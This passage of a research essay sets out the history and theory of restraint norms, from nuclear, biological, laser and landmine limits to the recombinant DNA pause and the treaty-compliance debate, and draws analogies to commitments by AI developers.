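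These figures are lower than those of 2015, but they don't show that the taboo had recovered, because the 2024 participants came from a paid online panel in which more than four in five had been to college. The pattern within the study is better evidence. Most participants had some aversion to nuclear use, but many gave up that aversion as the number of endangered soldiers rose. This looks more like Paul's tradition than a taboo, at least among the public.

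But the public does not order nuclear strikes. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* points out that the experiments left out the foreign policy officials and experts who would probably object as soon as a president seriously proposed one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff in the scenarios gave no opinion. Lawyers, Guns & Money similarly noted in 2011 that hardly anyone in either party in Washington was talking about a preventive nuclear attack on Iran, though some policymakers had favoured preventive nuclear war fifty years earlier. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object more generally that such scenarios lack real political stakes, so they built their own experiment around Donald Trump's statements on nuclear weapons in the 2016 election campaign. *Nuclear Shibboleths* calls the evidence on public attitudes impressive but the theory behind it too flawed to explain why states have not used the bomb.

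Tannenwald's account suggests how institutions could preserve a norm that voters would readily drop. Because of treaties on nuclear-free zones and promises not to attack non-nuclear states with nuclear weapons, a government would have to defend a nuclear strike in more forums. The US Army and Marines gave up their nuclear weapons, and the armed forces built up conventional alternatives. An official who wanted to use the bomb in a limited war would therefore have to argue against colleagues, allies, lawyers and existing plans.

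This reply is persuasive about the past, because officials have turned down several opportunities to use nuclear weapons, but it is less reassuring about the future. An American president can order a launch without anyone else's consent, and the surveys suggest voters might not punish the decision. Slovic and colleagues think leaders may share the biases of their survey respondents, although they tested only the public. If the norm depends on a fairly small number of officials, it also depends on who appoints them.

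### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, even for retaliation, and limit its biological research to defence. The following February he extended the decision to toxins, poisons that living things produce. He asked other countries for nothing in return.

Nixon's government already doubted that it needed biological weapons. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that germs could infect people across a large area, but a weapon that depends on the weather and takes days to work is of little use to a commander in battle. The United States also had nuclear weapons for retaliating against cities. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who lobbied Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, argued that germ weapons would mainly help countries too poor to build a nuclear bomb, and that the United States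 should not set them an example. The government also wanted to calm public anger over chemical warfare. Thousands of sheep had died in Utah in 1968 after the army tested nerve gas nearby, and American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

So Nixon's decision involved a large selection effect, but it still changed American conduct. The army destroyed its stocks, and part of its main biological laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a centre for cancer research. The government complied almost completely, though in 1975 the CIA admitted that some of its officers had kept a small quantity of shellfish toxin despite the president's order.

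The declaration also helped to produce a treaty. Britain had proposed a separate convention on biological weapons in 1968, but the Soviet Union insisted until 1971 on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It went well beyond the Geneva Protocol's ban on use by prohibiting parties from developing, producing or keeping biological agents or toxins, except in types and quantities that have a peaceful or protective purpose.

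The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials accepted this because they were giving up the weapons anyway and did not think a cheater would gain much.

The Soviet Union violated the convention with a weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. At about the time the convention was being finished, Soviet scientists persuaded the leadership that new methods in molecular biology could produce much better weapons. In the early 1970s the government created Biopreparat, an organisation that developed germ weapons under the cover of civilian research. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat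 scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, so neither Nixon's declaration nor the convention created this programme, but they did not stop it from expanding. According to former Soviet scientists, many of their colleagues assumed that the United States was still making germ weapons in secret. Nixon had in fact ended the American programme but had no way to prove it to people who expected him to lie, which is a basic weakness of a unilateral promise about something easy to hide.

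Like the Soviet Union, South Africa developed biological agents while a party to the convention, in the 1980s. Iraq developed them after signing the convention but before ratifying it. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying it would not catch cheaters and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk.

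The limit on biological weapons has changed what governments say more than what they do. No government now claims a right to possess these weapons, and those that made them hid it. Secrecy made the programmes harder to expand openly or integrate with ordinary forces, so the norm may have somewhat constrained even violators. The size of this effect is hard to judge, because the Soviet Union would have had military reasons to conceal its most advanced weapons anyway.

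### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists made their own rules for genetic engineering before any government required them to. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off the experiment. Within two years, researchers had found a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different species, and many laboratories could soon do similar work.

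In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. Some of the signatories wanted to do this work themselves. The group had no authority over anyone else, but no scientist is known to have broken the moratorium.

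The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with a conditional limit. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required more secure laboratories and engineered organisms that were less able to survive outside them. The participants also ruled out a few of the most hazardous experiments for the time being.

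The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biological research, adopted this approach in guidelines it issued in June 1976. A laboratory that broke them could lose its funding. The guidelines did not apply to private companies, though many said they would follow them.

Researchers probably gave up little by complying with the original pause. Everyone had stopped at once, so nobody lost much ground to a rival, and the field was small enough that a cheater would have struggled to publish. Compliance was harder in 1977, when several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, a potentially very profitable drug. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. Although the rule did not prevent this breach, it made them destroy the resulting material, losing weeks of work during the race,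 and repeat the work with an approved carrier.

NIH relaxed the guidelines from the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments no longer needed special precautions. The scientists at Asilomar had said that the rules should change as knowledge improved. Tests had since shown that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut, and years of experiments had not produced the accidents that people feared. A conditional limit should loosen when the reason for it weakens. One could still call the change norm erosion, since the people who wanted looser rules were largely the people advising NIH on them, but it would have been more worrying without this evidence.

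The organisers of the Asilomar conference got agreement partly by keeping the agenda narrow. They concentrated on laboratory accidents and left out biological warfare and the alteration of human genes. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly preparing to use the same techniques for weapons.

### Gene-edited babies

Human gene editing became a pressing question after 2012, when researchers developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting and changing DNA. Editing an embryo alters the germline, so the person who develops from it can pass the change to their children. In December 2015, the science academies of the United States, Britain and China convened an international summit in Washington. Its organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness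 and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate.

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. His experiment met neither condition. The girls did not need the procedure, since doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection from their HIV-positive father, and the edits had not reproduced the natural mutation he was aiming for. Chinese government guidelines from 2003 also prohibited the experiment but specified no criminal penalty.

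The 2015 statement left He Jiankui some room to argue because it did not call for a ban or moratorium. In 2017, a committee of the US national academies said that trials of germline editing might one day be permissible under strict conditions. Supporters of a conditional limit could see this as a reasonable way to allow for a future treatment, but a scientist who wanted to be first could read it as permission to decide for himself that trials could begin.

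The response was much stronger than anything threatened in the declaration. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment, He's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later amended its criminal law to cover the implantation of edited embryos. In March 2019, a group of scientists from seven countries, including some of CRISPR's pioneers, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical germline editing. Not everyone in the field agreed that a moratorium would help.

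The case of Denis Rebrikov, the next person who wanted to break the norm, is a more useful sign of its strength. Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he planned to implant edited embryos. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he did not go ahead at the time. The scandal in China probably influenced this more than the 2015 declaration did. But the declaration gave governments and scientists an agreed standard for condemning He Jiankui, and without it they might have spent more of 2018 arguing about whether he had done anything wrong.

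### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s, armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and it was clear that lasers could also blind people at long range. In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland began pressing for a ban on blinding laser weapons, with support from the International Committee of the Red Cross. The United States resisted, then adopted a policy against these weapons in September 1995. On 13 October 1995, states meeting in Vienna agreed on a protocol to an existing convention on inhumane weapons, which came into force in 1998.

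The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind permanently "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". This wording avoids the "sole object" problem of the 1899 gas declaration. But the protocol does not ban making or owning these weapons, and it allows lasers that damage enemy sensors or temporarily dazzle people, even if they sometimes blind a soldier by accident.

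This ban was anticipatory, but only narrowly. In 1995 a Chinese company was already advertising a portable laser at arms fairs that could injure eyes at distances of two kilometres or more. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser for use against enemy optical equipment, which could also have harmed anyone looking through that equipment, but the Pentagon cancelled the weapon that October. Since then, no army is known to have blinded enemy soldiers with lasers in battle on a large scale.

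Armies gave up little by accepting the protocol's ban on blinding lasers. They already had bullets and shells for stopping enemy soldiers, and they could keep the laser equipment they valued most. They also had reason to fear the weapon being used against them, particularly against their pilots. If these facts are enough to explain the restraint, the ban may simply have formalized how little interest there already was in blinding lasers.

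The timing probably still mattered, because it helped to limit what armies had to give up. In 1995 no army had laser troops or a doctrine for using laser weapons, and no large industry depended on selling them. The cancelled American programme suggests that at least one army would have acquired something close to a blinding laser if the negotiations had started five years later. Its rivals might then have wanted their own.

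An early date cannot have been enough, though. The ban on bombing from balloons came much earlier in the development of its technology, and the great powers abandoned it when aircraft improved. Lasers have improved too, and several armed forces now have ones that can burn through drones. The protocol has not come under similar military pressure because it never prohibited those lasers. Its drafters banned only a use that armies could do without, and a campaign to ban all laser weapons would almost certainly have failed in 1995.

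## Research on how norms spread, hold and wear away

Governments banned blinding lasers when hardly any army had them. Two years later, 122 governments signed a ban on anti-personnel landmines, which armies had used for generations. Support for the landmine ban spread so quickly that Finnemore and Sikkink used it, along with women's suffrage, to illustrate a general theory of how norms spread between states. Five countries have since left the treaty. An AI developer's promise can likewise constrain later developers only if something leads them to adopt it and keep to it.

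### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation, and argue that different people drive each stage for different reasons.

Norms emerge because people known as norm entrepreneurs persuade others to accept them. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, was appalled by what he saw at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Finnemore and Sikkink think it is very hard to explain what motivates such people without referring to empathy, altruism or belief in an ideal. Many norm entrepreneurs, like the suffragists, also act on a new understanding of their own interests, and then have to convince the people who supposedly share those interests.

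Norm entrepreneurs, the people who campaign for a new norm, need an organisation to work from and a description of the problem that other people will accept. Campaigners against female genital mutilation made little progress while they called it "female circumcision", because many people approve of male circumcision. They did better once they called it mutilation and presented it as violence against women. Some norm entrepreneurs also break existing standards on purpose, as the suffragettes did when they smashed windows and refused to pay taxes.

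Once enough states have accepted a norm, it can cascade. Governments that already follow it, international organisations and campaign networks praise states that join and criticise those that don't, sometimes adding rewards or sanctions. A government may give in because it wants to look legitimate abroad, which also helps it at home, where citizens compare it with other governments. It may want to show that it belongs to a group, such as liberal or European states, or its leaders may want others to think well of them. A late adopter can act on any of these motives without finding the original argument convincing, so many states can sign on during a cascade without much commitment to the norm itself.

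In the last stage, people stop debating the norm. This happens largely through professions, and otherwise through habit. Professional training teaches doctors, soldiers and lawyers what to value as well as what to do, and the institutions that employ them gradually adopt the same priorities. A limit on AI would have reached this stage if engineers refused certain work as malpractice, regardless of their chief executive's current position.

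The history of women's suffrage is the main evidence for the change between the first two stages. The campaign began with the Seneca Falls convention in the United States in 1848, and it took until 1930 for twenty countries to give women the vote. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, countries acted only under strong pressure from their own suffrage organisations, but afterwards some acted without any. The first adopters, New Zealand, Australia and Finland, were not great powers, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later.

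The figures exaggerate the acceleration somewhat. No country gave women the vote nationally until New Zealand did in 1893, so the first twenty adoptions took only 37 years. Counting from 1893, adoption was four to five times as fast after 1930, rather than about ten times. The later period also includes the end of the Second World War, when France, Italy and Japan extended the vote to women, Japan under American occupation, so imitation cannot account for all forty-eight later adoptions. Some governments acted without domestic pressure, which is better evidence of a cascade than the speed of adoption.

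### How many adopters, and which ones

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of states have adopted them. Twenty states made up about a third of the total in 1930, and by May 1997 about sixty governments, again roughly a third, supported a ban on landmines. States signed the mine treaty that December, and it came into force in March 1999. Finnemore and Sikkink say that 124 states ratified it in December 1997, but that was the signing, and Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) puts the number of signatories at 122.

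Two cases are too few to establish a constant, especially since researchers found both thresholds afterwards by looking for when adoption sped up. The rush to sign the mine treaty also has a simpler explanation, which is that governments shared a deadline. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return to Ottawa in fourteen months with a treaty ready to sign. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will. Twenty years later, Romaniuk and Grice (2018), in *Norm Evolution Theory and World Politics*, wrote that scholars still did not fully understand how or why norms emerge and change.

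It also matters which states adopt a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it. Britain and France were critical to the mine ban because they produced mines, and their decision to support it in mid-1997 may have helped set off the cascade. A country that neither made nor used mines was not critical in this sense. A state can also be critical because others admire it, as many admired South Africa under Nelson Mandela. Not every critical state has to agree, and the mine ban norm spread even though the United States first supported a ban and then refused the treaty.

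For AI, this makes counting signatories nearly useless. A company that cannot train an expert hacking model gives up nothing by promising not to release one. The critical adopters are the few developers that can train such a model and the governments that might order them to.

Finnemore and Sikkink warn that many emerging norms never reach a tipping point. Many campaigners for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, with similar energy and organisation, but that campaign did not spread internationally in the same way. Theories built on successes tend to overlook such failures. One suggested explanation for the difference is that norms spread best when they promise legal equality or protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, particularly if the chain from cause to injury is short. The norm against landmines met this condition, and photographs of people maimed by mines made the harm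 visible. A rule against AI hacking would not meet it, since an intrusion usually injures people indirectly, if at all, and produces no comparable photographs.

### Tipping a group of strangers

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) used a small experiment with 194 people recruited online to test how large a campaign must be to change a social convention. They formed ten groups of 20 to 30 and paired members at random in each round. Both partners saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Players did not know how large their group was, but every group quickly settled on one name.

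The experimenters then added confederates who kept using a different name. They ran five trials, each with one group in which confederates made up less than 25% of the players and another in which they made up between 25% and 31%. At the end, on average only 6% of the ordinary players in the groups with fewer confederates were using the new name, compared with between 72% and 100% in the groups with more. The largest minority that failed was 21%, and in one trial a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

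A committed quarter of a group can win over the rest because its members never give in, while everyone else responds to recent experience. In the model, each uncommitted player chooses the name that would have earned the most over roughly the last dozen rounds. Occasionally, one of them happens to meet mostly committed players and switches to their name, which makes the next player slightly more likely to encounter it. If players had shorter memories, a smaller minority would be enough.

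Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% figure to be universal. People can be attached to old habits, although in the researchers' simulations a bias towards the old name only slightly increased the size of the minority needed to replace it. A bigger obstacle to applying the result to weapons is that participants earned the same whichever name they agreed on. Once everyone has agreed on a name, nobody can profit by secretly using another. But a country that gives up a weapon may lose a war to one that keeps it, and it may be most tempted to cheat when every other country has disarmed. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how a common definition or reporting format for AI might spread than about whether developers would give up something valuable.

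A later laboratory study, *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, comes somewhat closer to restraint that requires sacrifice. Its players' preferences changed gradually, and they had to weigh the benefit of leaving an old norm against the disadvantage of being out of step with the others. In *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a column about the study, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler point out that it is hard to know whether a norm accurately reflects what a society currently thinks, because pressure to conform can keep the norm in place after attitudes have changed. But in this experiment, too, the first person to deviate loses by it, whereas the first country to break a weapons ban may gain.

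### A game of costly restraint

A simple game shows how this temptation affects a tipping point. Two actors each decide whether to use a weapon or refrain. Each gets 3 points if both refrain and 1 point if both use it. If only one uses it, that actor gets T points (T for temptation) and the other gets 0.

Suppose that an actor does not know whom it will face, but knows that a share p of the others refrain. If it refrains, it gets 3 from those and 0 from the rest, for an average of 3p. If it uses the weapon, it gets T from those who refrain and 1 from the rest, for an average of Tp + (1 − p). Refraining is at least as good when

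3p ≥ Tp + 1 − p.

Collecting the terms in p gives (4 − T)p ≥ 1, so for any T below 4 the condition is

p ≥ 1/(4 − T).

At T = 2, refraining is the best choice once half of the others refrain. At T = 2.8, the share needed is 1/1.2, or about 83%. At T = 3, the two choices are equally good even if everyone else refrains. Above T = 3, the share needed exceeds 100%, so using the weapon is always better.

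The threshold is a tipping point. Above it, self-interested actors join those refraining and raise the share further, while below it they drop out one after another. The formula also shows why no single threshold fits every norm. A threshold of one third corresponds to T = 1, where attacking someone who has given up the weapon brings no more than a fight in which both sides use it, and this is true of few weapons that anybody wants to ban.

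Norm entrepreneurs can change the temptation T itself. Finnemore and Sikkink describe them as calculating strategists who aim to change what other players want. If T is 3.5, but an actor that attacks someone who has refrained loses 0.7 in reputation, the effective temptation falls to 2.8. Restraint, which was not worthwhile however many others refrained, now becomes worthwhile once 83% of them do. But a reputation can suffer only if enough people already disapprove.

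Restraint can last despite a higher temptation if the same two actors keep meeting. Suppose T = 3.5 and both refrain until one detects a breach, after which both use the weapon in every round. Patience, written δ (delta), is how much a point in the next round is worth compared with a point now. If δ is 0.2, the later point is worth a fifth as much. An actor that thinks there may be no next round should also have a lower δ.

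Cheating once gains 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 immediately. If the other side notices, the cheat gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. The present value of losing 2 points each time is 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ and so on, which adds up to 2δ/(1 − δ). If the probability of detection is d, refraining is at least as good when

0.5 ≤ d × 2δ/(1 − δ).

If the other side always notices a breach, d is 1. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 0.5 − 0.5δ ≤ 2δ, so δ must be at least 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. If it notices one breach in ten, d is 0.1 and the right-hand side is 0.2δ, so δ must be at least 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. A side that cheats unnoticed faces the same choice in the next round, so if cheating once would not leave it better off, neither would cheating repeatedly.

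| Temptation (T) | Share of others that must refrain, in a single meeting | Patience needed if breaches are always seen | Patience needed if one in ten is seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | None | None |
| 2.8 | 83% | None | None |
| 3.5 | Impossible | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | Impossible | 0.5 | 0.91 |

The bottom row shows how an early limit could fail as technology improves, even if nobody's character or sincerity changes. When the great powers renounced bombing from balloons, they had little temptation to break the promise because the weapon barely worked. As the temptation grows, keeping the same promise takes more patience or better detection. Detection matters especially for things that are easy to hide, such as a germ laboratory or, possibly, a hacking model that a developer uses only internally.

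The game assumes that the victim cannot infer a breach from its own losses, which fits secret preparations better than open attacks. The only punishment is the victim's own use of the weapon, so there is no protection for those who cannot retaliate, such as Ethiopia when Italy attacked it with gas. Mutual use is also always a stable outcome, even when restraint would be better for both sides, and an agreed limit can help them settle on restraint.

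### Norms that weaken without dying

In the game, one detected breach ends restraint for good. Real norms usually decline less neatly, and researchers disagree about whether they die at all. *Why norms rarely die* lists several norms that scholars have declared dead or dying, including those against the use of force, torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare. It argues that none is dead. Compliance rises and falls, interpretations shift, and states create exceptions or extend a norm to new kinds of behaviour.

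The disagreement is partly about when a norm counts as dead. The submarine rule remained law after navies on both sides of the Second World War had broken it, so it was dead only if judged by conduct rather than legal texts. Conduct matters more to the people on the ships, but a surviving text gives later negotiators something to restore, as the broken promise on gas did after 1918.

Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, examine why some successful challenges abolish a norm while others only limit it. From six cases they conclude that when a norm is not part of an international system of negotiation, states challenge it by not complying. This is plausible, since a government that dislikes a rule and has nowhere to renegotiate it can only obey or break it. An AI developer has no such forum either, but it can rewrite its own policy, so it may never need to break it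 openly.

Arguing about a norm does not always weaken it. Deitelhoff (2013) sorts such arguments into types, using the whaling ban and the responsibility to protect (the idea that states should act against mass atrocities elsewhere) as examples. The important difference is between disputing whether a rule covers a particular case, as a government does when it says its whaling is for science, and disputing whether the rule should exist, as a government does when it says there is nothing wrong with commercial whaling. The first government still accepts that commercial whaling needs an excuse. Disputes over particular cases can even make a norm clearer, although enough exceptions will eventually leave little of it.

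*Why norms rarely die* uses the word "saboteurs" for actors who try to weaken or reverse an established norm. Opponents of a new norm have an easier task because they are defending what people already do, and where decisions require consensus, a single objection may be enough to block it. The mid-1990s talks on mines took place under the same consensus-based convention as the blinding-laser protocol, so states that relied on mines could hold the result to modest restrictions. Campaigners and supportive governments then negotiated a complete ban, the Ottawa Treaty, outside that convention, but Russia, China and the United States never joined it.

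If campaigners for any limit on AI wait for every important actor to agree, the most reluctant one decides how strict the limit is. They can get a much stricter limit by going ahead without the reluctant actors, but those who sign will then have competitors who have not.

### Leaving the mine and cluster-munition treaties

No country left the Ottawa Treaty for a quarter of a century. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026) reports that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then withdrew in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from Russia. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026.

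Ukraine is a party too, but the treaty does not let a country complete its withdrawal while it is at war. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty while it fought Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the annual *Landmine Monitor* report, calls this unlawful and says that Ukraine has made and used new mines, including some delivered by drone.

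These are a small proportion of the treaty's members. Human Rights Watch counts 162 remaining parties, including Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which joined during the latest reporting period. Parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 157 say they have none in stock.

Which countries have left is more worrying for the norm than the total. Eight countries that share a land border with Russia had joined the treaty. Five have left and Ukraine claims to have suspended it, so the only two still fully inside are Norway and Belarus, which is Russia's ally. The game above assumed that each actor might meet any other, so the result depended on the share of the whole world that refrained. But Finland's likely opponent is Russia, which uses mines on a huge scale, and in the game refraining against a user scores 0 however many distant countries have signed. Most parties have never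 had to decide whether to refrain against such an opponent, so their compliance is weak evidence of what they would do if they had to.

Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but unlike the five it has kept its promise. It hosted the negotiations on the treaty's text in 1997, so it may care more about the treaty or have more reputation to lose. But its border with Russia is short and far from its main cities, which makes mines less useful to it than to Estonia.

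The withdrawals arguably show some respect for the norm, though more for legal procedure than for the limit itself. The five governments gave notice and left openly when they could have built up stocks in secret, and Ukraine claimed a legal right to suspend the treaty instead of defending mines in general. But Poland's plans treat mines as an ordinary weapon. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers and that Polish officials have raised the prospect of exporting them to allies.

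The withdrawals also show that a war can weaken a norm in countries that are not fighting in it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) lists norm erosion as one of five conditions through which smaller wars could make advanced AI more dangerous.

Finland destroyed its stockpile while it was a party to the treaty and, according to The National, does not plan to begin producing its one million new mines until 2028. The treaty will therefore have kept Finland from mining its border for some years after Finland stopped supporting it. A promise to destroy something and close its factories can still limit whoever made it after they abandon it, unlike a promise merely not to use it.

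The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives, some of which lie unexploded for years. Lithuania became the first country to leave it, in March 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any party to the convention since countries adopted it.

Non-parties have shown much less restraint. Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* (2026) lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users in the latest reporting period and says researchers found evidence of new production in nine countries. Russia has long argued that these weapons are lawful, which challenges the norm itself. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) adds that Israel, which announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making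 cluster munitions, has since signed a three-year contract with the United States.

The parties' clean record may partly be a selection effect, since most of the countries that joined may not have expected to need cluster munitions. Lithuania, a rare case of a party whose expectations changed, left without having used any.

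## Research on whether promises bind or only reveal who was willing

A treaty can look effective without changing anyone's behaviour if the states that join it were already willing to comply, as is suspected of the parties to the cluster-munition convention.

Suppose that 40 governments are considering a ban. Twenty are willing and would comply 90% of the time with or without it. The other twenty are unwilling and would comply 30% of the time, again with or without it. Eighteen willing governments and two unwilling ones sign. Average compliance among the signers is

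(18 × 90% + 2 × 30%) / 20 = 84%,

and among the non-signers it is

(2 × 90% + 18 × 30%) / 20 = 36%.

The ban caused none of the 48-percentage-point gap. The gap would disappear if a researcher could compare willing signers with willing non-signers, but willingness is hard to observe.

The same arithmetic can also hide a real effect, since a treaty could strongly constrain its few unwilling members and still barely change the average. Suppose the ban doubled compliance among unwilling governments that signed, from 30% to 60%. The signers' average would rise only from 84% to 87%, because just two such governments signed.

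### A promise about foreign currency

The selection effect is hard to measure in weapons bans because there are few of them and violators hide what they do. Political scientists have instead argued about Article VIII of the agreement that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts this article promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest. For example, its government has to let an importer obtain the foreign currency it owes a supplier abroad. Governments short of foreign currency are often tempted to ration it. Countries accept the article voluntarily and can't withdraw their acceptance. The IMF rarely punishes violations, but it publishes data showing who complied.

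Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used yearly records on 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 to estimate how likely a country was to restrict payments with and without a commitment not to. The estimates accounted for growth, reserves, balance of payments, use of IMF loans and the time since the country's last restrictions. For otherwise identical countries, the probability was 87% without the commitment and 69% with it. The difference peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country's last restrictions and had almost disappeared by the sixth year.

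Simmons argues that governments complied to protect their reputation with investors and traders. Countries that had made the commitment were more likely to keep it if their neighbours did and if they had a strong rule of law at home, while being a democracy made little difference. Pressure from the IMF does not explain the pattern, since countries using its loans were more likely to break the rule. Simmons did not model the selection effect, in which governments promise only what they would have done anyway. She thought this unlikely because a permanent promise was bound to become inconvenient at times governments had not foreseen.

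von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the data. She compared the problem to a drug trial in which people choose for themselves whether to take the drug. The sick would take it and the healthy would not, so a comparison of the two groups' health would say little about whether it worked. In her data, countries that had signed restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations and countries that had not signed did so in 76%. This gap of 50 points is about as large as the one in the invented example.

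Much of the change also came before countries signed. Starting about four years before signing, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF usually encouraged a country to remove its restrictions first and only then urged it to sign, so signing partly certified what the country had already done. Even long before they signed, countries that eventually did so also restricted payments less than countries that never signed.

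Von Stein used three equations to separate the effect of the promise from the willingness behind it. One predicts whether a country signs, and the others predict restrictions among signatories and non-signatories. Each has an error term for factors missing from the data, such as how sincerely a government believes in open markets. If these factors make a country more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments, the error terms for signing and restricting will be negatively correlated. For signatories, she estimated a correlation of −0.53, too strong to be plausibly due to chance. After she allowed for it, the commitment lowered the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year of liberalisation and by almost nothing after that.

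She concluded that the article worked mainly as a screen. Getting ready to sign took political effort, and a government that did not intend to comply would not bother. Investors could therefore learn about a government's intentions from its signature, even if signing hardly constrained it.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. If signing is burdensome, only governments that mean to comply should sign. When some of them later face an unexpected crisis, they may try harder to avoid restrictions than a government that promised nothing, because their reputation is at stake. Simmons and Hopkins would also count some of the improvement before signing as an effect of the treaty, since a government may change its policy because it plans to sign. Von Stein had considered this possibility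 but doubted it, partly because some countries resumed restrictions soon after signing, which would have undone any reputation they had built.

Simmons and Hopkins raise statistical objections that are fairly damaging to her estimate. Her model included a variable marking the years after a country signed, which perfectly predicts that it has signed, and models of this type cannot give reliable estimates with such a variable. They also reran her model without its correction for hidden selection, changing nothing else. For a country one year past its last restrictions, the estimated effect was 16 points without the correction and 13 with it. Most of the fall from the original 27 points therefore came from her other choices, especially how she accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions.

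Simmons and Hopkins then compared countries that signed with similar countries that did not. They found close matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data. The matched countries had restricted payments equally often in the previous four years and had similar economies. They were also similar in their openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system, which Simmons and Hopkins used as signs of political will. Signing lowered the probability of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signing and 24.2 points in the year after. The samples were small and the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the later year runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points.

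Matching still can't account for a government's change of mind. A new government might decide to open its economy, then lift its restrictions and sign Article VIII within a few months. Until then it would look like its match, so the method would attribute the effects of that decision to the treaty. In one matched sample, about two thirds of the signatories still had restrictions the year before they signed, and the IMF generally made countries remove them on joining. Part of the measured effect probably comes from this entry requirement rather than the fear of breaking a promise. An entry requirement can influence governments, but a pledge that anyone can make by press release doesn't have one.

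Both sides found some effect in the first years and almost none later. But Simmons suggests that over time governments dismantle the offices that administer currency controls, and businesses adjust to operating without the controls. If so, a promise that holds for only a few years could have a lasting effect by keeping a country from restoring the controls while that is still easy.

### Who punishes a broken promise?

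Simmons's explanation requires someone to punish the government for breaking its word. Investors can punish a broken currency promise by moving their money elsewhere. For military promises, political scientists have looked mostly at voters. They use the term "audience costs" for the support or reputation that a leader loses by going back on a public commitment. The prospect of this loss binds the leader to the commitment.

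In survey experiments published in 2007, Michael Tomz tested whether audience costs exist. Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out from the beginning. In others he threatened to use force and then did nothing. The neighbour got no help in either case, but respondents disapproved more of the president who had made an empty threat, and many worried about the reputation of the United States. Since Tomz assigned the versions at random, the selection effect cannot explain this difference.

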